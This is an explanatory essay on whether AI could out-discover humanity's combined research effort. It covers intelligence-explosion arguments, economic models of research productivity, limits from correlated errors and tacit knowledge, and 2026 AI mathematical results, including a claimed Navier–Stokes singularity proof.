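# Will AI surpass humanity's collective knowledge and discovery, and what would that mean for human planning?

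## What would it mean for AI to surpass humanity's collective knowledge?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do part of the world's research. They read papers, write code and analyse data, and sometimes they find results that nobody knew before. Some researchers expect AI to make discoveries faster than all the world's scientists, engineers and research institutions combined. Others expect slow experiments and the growing difficulty of research to keep the change gradual. The disagreement matters outside science because governments, companies and universities make plans that run for years or decades, and those plans depend on assumptions about what people will know and be able to build by the time they end.

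### Three comparisons and two quantities

A claim that AI will "surpass" people needs to specify which people. A system might outdo one expert, such as the best living number theorist, or the largest research organisation, where thousands of specialists share equipment and data. Or it might outdo all human researchers together, with all the knowledge they share through journals, conferences and teaching. Outdoing everyone is much harder than outdoing one expert, because humanity as a whole already solves problems that no one person could.

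The comparison also depends on whether we measure the stock of knowledge or the rate of discovery. The stock is everything people know at a given time, including tacit knowledge, which is know-how they use but have not written down. The rate is how much they add to that stock in a year.

Suppose an AI system has been trained on every published paper on batteries and can recall more of that literature than any chemist, and probably more than the whole staff of any one laboratory. If it finds five new working materials in a year, while the best chemist finds one and the world's battery researchers find three hundred, it surpasses the best chemist in both recall and rate of discovery but discovers far less than the profession. If it finds six hundred, it discovers more than the profession but may still have less knowledge, because technicians in battery plants have never published what they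 know about coating an electrode without cracking it.

AI could make discoveries faster than people do without coming to know much more than they do, because people can read what it finds. As long as they keep up, its discoveries add to human knowledge as well as its own, and the gap between the two stays small. The gap widens when results arrive faster than people can learn them, so whether AI surpasses humanity's collective knowledge depends in large part on the limits of human learning.

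### Good's machine and the vocabulary that grew from it

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic form of this claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

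Good also answered an objection of the time, that nobody would pay for a machine as intelligent as a person because human reproduction is cheaper. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor buy, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Good gave no calculation to support this guess.

The loop in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. This research and engineering is known as AI R&D, and it depends on compute, the hardware and processing that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define Good's "intelligence explosion" more precisely than he did, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.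 The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. On this definition, an intelligence explosion and AI surpassing humanity are separate events. AI progress could speed up enormously but stall short of what all researchers can do together, or AI could overtake them gradually over several decades.

"Singularity" is a more ambiguous term. In mathematics it can mean that a curve reaches infinity at a finite time, as 1/(10 − t) does when t gets to 10. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used it to mean a point beyond which human prediction fails, and he considered the creation of superhuman intelligence its essence. A quantity that doubles every year forever never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense, but its growth might well lead to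 one in Vinge's sense.

Good's argument has a gap because it compares the machine with any one person, but no one person designs a modern computer. A machine could outperform every individual engineer without outperforming the engineering profession. Running many copies of the software could close this gap. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI R&D, at running costs like those of today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If that is right, AI would surpass the largest organisation, at least in headcount, soon after it surpasses the individual. But a million copies of one researcher may not discover as much as a million different researchers, and Good's definition doesn't address this.

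### Which of Bostrom's definitions reach all of humanity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field the term it now mostly uses, "superintelligence", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Under his general definition, a superintelligence greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general kinds of thinking. This compares AI with individual people, and common usage does the same. The EA Forum's *Superintelligence* page, for example, sets the bar at vastly exceeding "any human". A forecast of superintelligence is therefore usually a forecast of AI that far exceeds the best individual humans in nearly every intellectual task, and a writer who means humanity collectively has to say so.

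Bostrom then divides the idea into three forms. One, a speed superintelligence, does everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The definition compares it with one person, so whether it also surpasses humanity depends on how much faster it is. At ten thousand times human speed, it would put in about as many hours of thought as ten thousand researchers, but the world has millions of researchers. At a million times human speed, its hours would be comparable to theirs.

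Hours are a crude measure, though, and probably understate what a fast mind can do. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Groups have to split a problem into parts and spend effort communicating. Their advantage is that their members know different things, although, as the guide points out, a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

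Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. He loosely counts firms, countries and even humankind as cognitive systems, so a collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform humanity as it is today. His example is MegaEarth, an imagined planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, and new ideas would appear very quickly.

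One reader of the guide doubted that more scientists would produce correspondingly more discoveries. Using four lists of significant advances, this commenter found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised, arguing that a scientific community can recognise and absorb only so much, however many geniuses it contains. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems. Lists of famous advances are weak evidence on this point, because fame is scarce and list-makers tend to pick a few great names from every generation. But the doubt about MegaEarth is fair, and it applies just as much to a data centre full of artificial researchers.

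The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Although this definition also compares it with a single human mind, Bostrom suspects that it would surpass humanity's collective ability on certain problems. A great novelist can write a masterpiece that an office building full of hacks cannot. Similarly, there may be scientific problems, with many interlocking parts and no steps that anyone can check separately, that no number of ordinary people could solve. Bostrom concedes that the concept is murky, and nobody has any experience of minds above the human range. The case for it rests on the analogy with animals and on people who lack one specific mental ability, such as recognising tunes, but whose minds otherwise work normally.

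Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom says a system reaches the "civilization baseline" when it matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and becomes a "strong superintelligence" when it vastly exceeds that. He sets the baseline at the time of writing, 2014. This date matters because collective intelligence grows. World population alone has risen at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and by Pleistocene standards modern civilization might already count as a superintelligence.

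A fixed baseline makes the definition usable, but it can mean either researchers working without AI or researchers working with the best AI. Human researchers in 2026 work with AI, and inside the companies that build AI systems, those systems now write most of the code, according to Chan and colleagues. Researchers who work without AI are therefore a vanishing group in some fields. If the baseline is researchers with the best AI, then AI is ahead only when the people add nothing. Forecasters who give different dates are sometimes using different baselines.

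AI could also overtake humanity at different times in different fields, which a single line on a chart doesn't show. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow domains, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it does so generally. It could therefore surpass humanity's collective knowledge of number theory years before it did so in medicine.

### How human research grows

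AI would have to outpace a system that has grown mostly by adding people. Chan and colleagues cite a figure showing that the number of researchers in the United States grew a hundredfold over seven decades, which works out at about 7% a year. Having more people allows a finer division of labour, which lets humanity collectively know more than any one person can.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) explains why knowledge is divided ever more finely among people. Newton said he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs, and the climb lengthens as knowledge accumulates. People can hand over machines and buildings by selling them, but each generation has to learn what earlier ones knew, because children are born knowing almost nothing. New researchers can train for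 longer, which leaves fewer years for discovery, or they can learn a narrower field and depend on colleagues for the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, which Ted Hoff conceived and developed with Stan Mazor. Neither really knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who by one historian's account was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

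To test whether this pattern is general, Jones examined 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and found the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch technical fields from one patent to the next, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33.

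Trends over time can have many causes, so comparing fields is more informative. Jones measured a field's depth by the tree of earlier patents behind each new one: the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Deeper fields had larger teams and narrower specialists. Drug patents listed 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But age at first invention hardly varied; it was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones attributes this to people choosing their field. If one field required many more years of study for the same expected income, newcomers would go elsewhere, so people in deeper fields specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams instead. The inventors with known ages are not a random sample, and patents cover invention better than basic science. Still, the burden of knowledge predicts this pattern, which a simple theory of longer schooling would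 not have predicted.

For the growth of knowledge as a whole, the important consequence is that each researcher achieves less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (their Jones is Charles, another economist), treat the rate of progress as a product:

*rate of progress = number of researchers × research productivity*

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling has held fairly steady for half a century, but it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed constant while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, productivity per researcher must have fallen to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. The industry has had to double its research workforce roughly once a decade to keep the same pace.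 They also find this tendency across a range of industries, products and firms. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* likewise describes how each improvement takes more research effort than before across varied domains.

Discovery continues as long as the number of researchers grows as fast as their productivity falls. Whether productivity appears to fall depends on the unit of output. Bloom and colleagues measure output as percentage growth. Someone who counted the transistors each researcher adds would see a huge rise instead, because every doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already had. A claim that AI discovers faster than humanity also depends on the unit, but few people who make it say which one they are using.

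For AI, the cause of the fall in research productivity matters more than its size. Economists often describe the fall as "fishing out", or the depletion effect, in which people find the easy ideas first and each further idea is harder to find. Jones allows that the burden of knowledge may underlie this effect or may be a separate drag on productivity. The two possibilities have very different implications for AI, because an AI system has to learn existing knowledge only once, and every copy then starts with it. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that periodically merge their memories, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour, though they would need to store knowledge in a common format. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones suggests that AI's ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may be an essential advantage, since any one person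 can master only a shrinking share of the total.

AI has no such exemption from depletion. If the next doubling of chip density is harder because engineers have used up the easy physics, it is harder for a machine too. Jones's patent data on inventors show that the burden of knowledge is real, but they cannot show how much of the eighteenfold rise it explains.

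## Why might AI out-discover all human researchers together?

The argument that AI could out-discover humanity starts from the fact that copies of an AI system avoid much of the burden of knowledge. A hundred mathematicians each need about twenty years of education, but a developer can train an AI system once, at great expense, and then run as many copies as its compute allows. If one copy can do the work of a good researcher, the number of researchers will depend on chips and electricity instead of schools and birth rates.

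### What copies can do that people cannot

A developer with extra compute can run more copies of an AI system or let each copy think for longer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought expect developers to use whichever mix is most productive. They point out that AI systems can run much faster than brains, and in parallel, so their training need not fit into a human lifetime. One system might spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that people discovered five years ago, and another might spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on a single problem.

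Breadth would also help AI, because each human expert knows only a small part of what humanity knows. Hoff and Mazor knew computer architecture but needed Faggin's expertise in chip-making, whereas a system expert in both fields would not have needed him. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that by early 2023 the best language models already had more general knowledge than any living person. But those models could not do research, which is much harder than recalling facts.

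Human researchers have to explain things to each other, and a team that takes on a new member loses weeks bringing that person up to date. Copies of an AI model can skip most of this, because new copies can start with the same working notes and identical weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The economist Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that they can then exchange code and experiment logs without years of education.

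Like other software, existing AI systems can be copied, cover many fields and share information directly. The uncertain premise is that a copy can do research as well as a good researcher. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems in 2026 complete AI R&D tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from only seconds in 2023. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish. The rest of the argument applies only once systems close that gap.

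### From growth in compute to parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse define "AI research effort" as all the thinking that AI systems contribute to research, measured by the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much. The compute available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a system of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Multiplying these trends, they find that the number of copies of such a system could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year.

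From these figures they conclude that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort. The 600 compares growth rates, not amounts of research. Growing 25-fold means an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth in human effort.

The falling cost is the less certain of the two trends. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in late 2022. By March 2025, a better model cost about $0.04. Chan and colleagues cite yearly price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the ability. These figures measure how quickly an ability becomes cheaper after some model has reached it. The argument depends on how quickly expert-level research will become cheaper, which nobody can measure yet. On the other hand, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold an underestimate, because it counts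 only additional copies and developers will also use their gains to make each copy smarter.

Even very rough numbers show how much depends on growth. Suppose AI research effort starts at one thousandth of the human total and grows twentyfold a year. After one year it is a fiftieth of the human total, after two years it is two fifths, and it reaches parity in about 2.3 years. If it only doubles each year, parity takes about ten. The general formula is:

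*years to parity = ln(human effort ÷ AI effort) ÷ ln(AI growth factor ÷ human growth factor)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a growth factor is the number by which effort multiplies each year, such as 20 for AI in the first case and 1.04 for people. The table leaves out the 4% human growth because it hardly matters, adding less than two weeks to the first answer and about seven months to the second.

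| Yearly growth of AI research effort | Years to parity from one thousandth | Years to parity from one millionth | AI effort one year after parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.0 | 19.9 | 2 times the human total |
| 5-fold | 4.3 | 8.6 | 5 times |
| 20-fold | 2.3 | 4.6 | 20 times |
| 25-fold | 2.1 | 4.3 | 25 times |

If AI research grows 25-fold a year, a thousandfold error in estimating its current level changes the date when it overtakes human research by only about two years. This is why people who expect fast growth tend not to worry much about how little research AI does today.

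The formula also helps in judging objections. If each AI researcher contributes only a hundredth of what supporters think, parity arrives about a year and a half later at twentyfold annual growth, or between six and seven years later if effort doubles annually. Such an objection only delays parity. To rule parity out, a critic has to show that AI's contribution will stop growing, or nearly stop, before it reaches the human total.

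Chan and colleagues instead start from existing hardware to calculate how many AI researchers could run. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough runtime compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI R&D tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and the team treats this as one researcher's daily output. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world has roughly ten million working researchers, so the central estimate for OpenAI alone is about twice the number of human researchers.

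If an expert-level system cost a hundred times more to run than today's systems do, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. The estimate also assigns all of OpenAI's runtime compute to research, though the company needs much of it to serve customers. And the models that produced those 500,000 tokens were not doing a full expert's work. The estimate is therefore best read as evidence that the chips to run a great many AI researchers already exist, if AI systems become good researchers at anything like current costs.

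### "A century in a decade"

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that with all this effort, AI would more likely than not produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in ten, measured by the pace of the past century. To illustrate, they compress the century after 1925 into a decade. On that timeline, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb.

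They use a standard model from growth economics, in which progress depends on research effort but with two kinds of diminishing returns. These are the depletion effect and the duplication effect, which means that doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles the pace of progress. Under their assumptions, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. If effort grew steadily by that much, it would average more than ninety times its starting level, while progress would average only ten times its old pace.

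They then compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after parity:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | No growth | 2-fold a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Compute for running systems | 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| Total growth in effort over ten years | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

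The conservative scenario assumes that power shortages have already stopped training runs from getting larger and that AI systems do not speed up the improvement of their own software. Even so, the model yields more than three hundred years' worth of progress in the decade. The argument is hard to dismiss because it requires 600-fold growth and the projection is 10 million-fold, so a critic can reject most of the projected growth and the remainder will still be enough.

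Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments, which AI thinking does not supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold. They do not derive this figure from data on any field, and it is the least supported step in the calculation. A larger allowance would be enough if experiments slow research by a fixed factor, but not if they set a maximum speed that no amount of thinking can raise.

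They reply that total progress is an average over fields and does not depend on the slowest. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance so far that the total reached a century's worth even if medicine did not advance at all. That is a reasonable way to define a total, but it makes the headline weaker than it sounds, since someone waiting for a cancer treatment would not recognise that decade as a century of progress. The model is another reason for caution. Economists have checked equations of this type against growth of a few per cent a year, as Chan and colleagues note, but here the model has to describe growth many times faster.

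### Why equal effort need not bring equal discovery

MacAskill and Moorhouse define research effort by what it contributes, but they get their figure of 25-fold growth by counting AI copies. This count measures contribution only if the millionth copy contributes as much as the first. Trammell explains that it may contribute less, because repeating the same research doesn't produce a second discovery, whereas a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. Extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results.

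Copies of one system are especially likely to repeat each other's work, because they think alike. Trammell argues that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would still be highly correlated. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein resisted the theory's reliance on chance for decades, and copies who shared his intuition would not have changed his mind.

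A standard statistical formula shows how costly this can be. Suppose *n* advisers make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging their opinions is then as good as averaging the opinions of

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent advisers. However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 1/*ρ*. If the correlation is 0.5, a million copies are worth two independent advisers. If it is 0.01, they are worth a hundred.

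A million copies of an AI with the same blind spot can still check a million different chemical compounds, and only one of them needs to find a proof. Much of research works this way, rather than like averaging opinions. The formula applies to the judgements that all the copies share, such as which theories deserve attention and which anomalies are probably measurement errors. These judgements decide what the copies work on, so an error in them can waste all their effort.

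Correlated errors could therefore prevent AI from out-discovering human researchers, not just delay it. If the correlation stays at its current level, adding copies eventually adds no further judgement, and AI's contribution to the most important choices in research stops growing. But the correlation could fall. Trammell says that today's AI teams are much less diverse than human teams of equal size and calls this a severe limitation, but he expects it to be temporary because developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain. They can train copies on different material or let them go on learning from different experience, and he thinks AI teams should eventually become more diverse than human ones. That is plausible, though he cites no team of AI systems that has achieved it.

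Headcount can also understate what AI would add. Chan and colleagues write that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. This could be an objection to the figure of 20 million researcher-equivalents if the copies turn out to be mediocre. But if developers can train one AI genius, they can copy it, which universities can't do with a human genius.

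### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A different objection concerns what AI systems have access to. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy. He argued that a planner would need all the relevant facts in one place, but that they exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone else knows of an idle machine or a colleague whose skills are going to waste. Hayek called this "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" and thought it was as useful to society as knowledge of better techniques.

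People use one another's knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce somewhere in the world, and its price rises. Buyers then use less tin, some by switching to substitutes, though hardly any know what caused the shortage. Humanity in this sense "knows" how to respond to a shortage of tin, though no single person does. If this counts as part of humanity's collective knowledge, an AI system that has read every book and paper is still missing a large part of it.

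Hayek made an exception for scientific knowledge, granting that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command it. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon know everything people know, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could discover new general laws faster than people do.

Science also depends on unwritten knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, which economists call Polanyi's paradox. An experienced chemist, for example, can often see that a reaction has gone wrong before they can explain how. If researchers learn such things only by working beside each other, an AI system trained on their publications will learn their results but miss much of the skill used to produce them.

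The main reply is that AI can gather this knowledge in other ways. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) revisit Hayek's argument and conclude that much knowledge once confined to one place can now move. Self-driving cars send back records of what happens on the road. Transcripts of skilled employees at work and recordings of where experts look let AI systems learn habits that those experts never put into words. An early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Those decisions would otherwise have depended on the manager's feel for the neighbourhood.

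In research, this could mean using cameras and machine logs to record how technicians in battery plants coat electrodes. A company would have to install the sensors and run them long enough to record the coating going wrong. That would take time and money in every plant, but it seems possible.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is more doubtful. Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek's point as being about how people adapt to change, which involves creating information as much as using it. A record of everything a shopkeeper knows today would not include what they would notice next month. Acemoglu infers that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with the true nature of dispersed information.

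Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own model gives this worry some support. In it, a café manager who owns the shop has a strong reason to study local tastes, because the knowledge would still be valuable if the manager and the franchise company stopped working together. Once headquarters can copy that knowledge and owns the shop, the manager has less to gain from acquiring it. They warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills. AI could then use up the existing local knowledge while people have little reason to gather more, unless its own sensors and robots gather it instead.

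Recordings may also leave gaps. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list physical skills, such as folding laundry, and rare cases as areas where little or no data exists. Radiologists, for instance, still have an edge over AI on unusual diagnoses. The two economists expect these gaps to shrink as systems collect more data and learn from fewer examples. Rare cases matter more in science than in retail, since many discoveries begin with an observation that fits no known pattern. An advantage in noticing such observations would keep people useful in research, though not necessarily ahead of AI. Unwritten knowledge could stop AI from out-discovering humans in a field where progress depends on craft that no instrument can record, but it can do little more than delay AI in fields that already work mainly with text, code and data.

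### Does intelligence belong to individuals or societies?

A further objection to this argument is that human inventiveness comes mostly from large, well-connected groups whose members learn from one another, and much less from individual cleverness. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls this the "collective brain." On this view, people reached the moon because thousands of generations had passed on and improved what they knew, not because they had much better brains than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago.

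François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras neural network library, used this idea against Good's intelligence explosion in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our brains, in books, computers, science and other shared tools. In his view, no individual can build an AI system better than a human mind, but civilisation might, after billions of people have worked towards it for thousands of years. Chollet inferred that a future AI would be no more able than one of us to build something greater than itself. It would add to civilisation's progress, which he described as roughly linear, without outpacing it.

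Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Players had built up knowledge of Go collectively over many generations, and no one person could have reinvented it and then beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero did both in three days, without studying any human games.

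This refutes any general rule that one system cannot outdo what a civilisation has accumulated, but it is less clear how far the example extends. Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games and see immediately who won each one. In mathematics and programming, too, a computer can often check an answer quickly. A biologist, however, may wait months for a result and then find that it is ambiguous. Yudkowsky anticipates that someone might draw a sharp line between Go and more general problems, and asks why anyone should think the line exists. It seems fair to answer that feedback is slower and less clear in some fields than in others, although this is a difference of degree and leaves mathematics on the same side as Go.

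Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, and thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Kasparov won, which shows how poorly people can combine their thinking by talking. The game is weaker evidence about science, where thousands of people work on different problems and do not have to agree on each step. It also gives some reason to doubt that a million copies of an average researcher could match humanity, because the larger group lost.

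Chollet claims that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. If that were true, adding artificial minds would accomplish almost nothing, and the case for AI out-discovering human researchers would fail. Yudkowsky replies that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to run their programs on ordinary computers, he would expect progress to speed up perhaps fiftyfold. That number is a guess, but some speed-up seems very likely, since the chip industry would hardly have multiplied its researchers eighteenfold to maintain Moore's law if more minds made no difference.

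The rest of Chollet's argument shows, at most, that one mind cannot do what a civilisation does. That does not rule out the case MacAskill and Moorhouse make, which relies on millions of AI researchers building on each other's results. If discoveries come from civilisations, the question is whether AI systems can form something like one.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, believe that they can and have begun to. They fully accept the collective view of intelligence and think it is almost certainly wrong to imagine the future of AI as a single giant mind. Each earlier leap in intelligence, they argue, came from a new way of joining minds together. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct the whole. Writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer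 periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

Evans and his co-authors see AI as the next step in this series. An AI agent with a difficult task can already create copies of itself, give each a different part of the work and combine the results. In earlier experiments, the researchers also looked at what happens inside a single model. They found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, did not improve simply by thinking for longer. As the models worked through a problem, they produced something like a debate, with questions and corrections from several points of view. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems rose, which suggests that the debate helped produce the right answers. Nobody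 had trained the models to debate, but the pattern grew stronger when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

That is evidence that argument helps artificial reasoning as well as human reasoning, but it does not show that AI societies can match human ones. All the voices in such a debate come from the same weights, so they may share the blind spots that worry Trammell. Groups of separate AI agents have also had mixed results. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 studies in which teams of agents often failed to beat one good agent working alone, and sometimes did worse, though newer systems have since surpassed the ones tested. Evans and colleagues suggest that the results were poor partly because almost nobody has applied a century of research on human teams to AI. Social scientists know a good deal about how group size, hierarchy and structured disagreement affect performance, and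 developers could use that knowledge to design how agents work together.

So the collective view of intelligence is a much stronger argument against a solitary genius machine than against AI out-discovering humanity. It implies that AI won't out-discover humanity while AI agents remain bad at working together. It would rule this out permanently only if human societies had something that artificial ones could never reproduce, and neither Chollet nor Evans and colleagues identify such a thing.

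Evans and colleagues raise a problem with comparing AI and human discovery. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, in groups whose membership keeps changing. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single agent with many other people in the afternoon. If discoveries come from such mixed groups, there may never be a separate AI total to compare with the human one. To judge which was ahead, someone would have to examine particular discoveries and work out what the people in each group had contributed.

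## What has AI discovered so far, and what did people still do?

Mathematics is a good field for examining particular discoveries because its open problems are public and a proof is either right or wrong. Between May and December 2026, AI systems settled four problems that people had worked on for decades, and the published accounts describe much of what the AI systems and the people each did.

### Four famous problems

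In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A rescaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, he thought the maximum was *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The mathematician Noga Alon believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry has thought about this problem.

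In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements contain at least *n*^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a δ this small is enough, because a fixed amount eventually exceeds one that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

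Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create more unit distances. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used tools that number theorists knew well but had not expected to matter in plane geometry.

OpenAI's staff had given the model a collection of Erdős problems, and it found the whole argument for this one without further guidance. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. One of them was Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Kucharski writes in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence* that Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had written it.

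People had a larger part in the next result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. If it doesn't, it develops a mathematical singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question of whether this can happen one of its seven Millennium Prize problems.

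OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest. A vortex spirals inward, becoming thinner and faster while its energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in September, 88 hours after the first agents started work. They produced about 130 billion tokens. Chan and colleagues treat 500,000 tokens as one researcher's daily output. By that measure, the agents did 260,000 days of research, or about a thousand working years. Much of this was probably repetition and dead ends, but no mathematics institute has enough staff to do that much work in four days.

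OpenAI's employees made several important decisions. They began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. When about a hundred agents solved an easier version, for fluids without viscosity, the staff decided to focus on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents to it from other Millennium problems and gave them the solution to the easier version. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used another AI tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them. Trammell worries that copies of one system will all make the same choices, but here people supplied some of the variety.

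According to Quanta Magazine, both OpenAI and a rival team also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, which departed radically from what most mathematicians were trying. The rivals were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster announced that he and Alpöge had solved several closely related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's.

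Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, which raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

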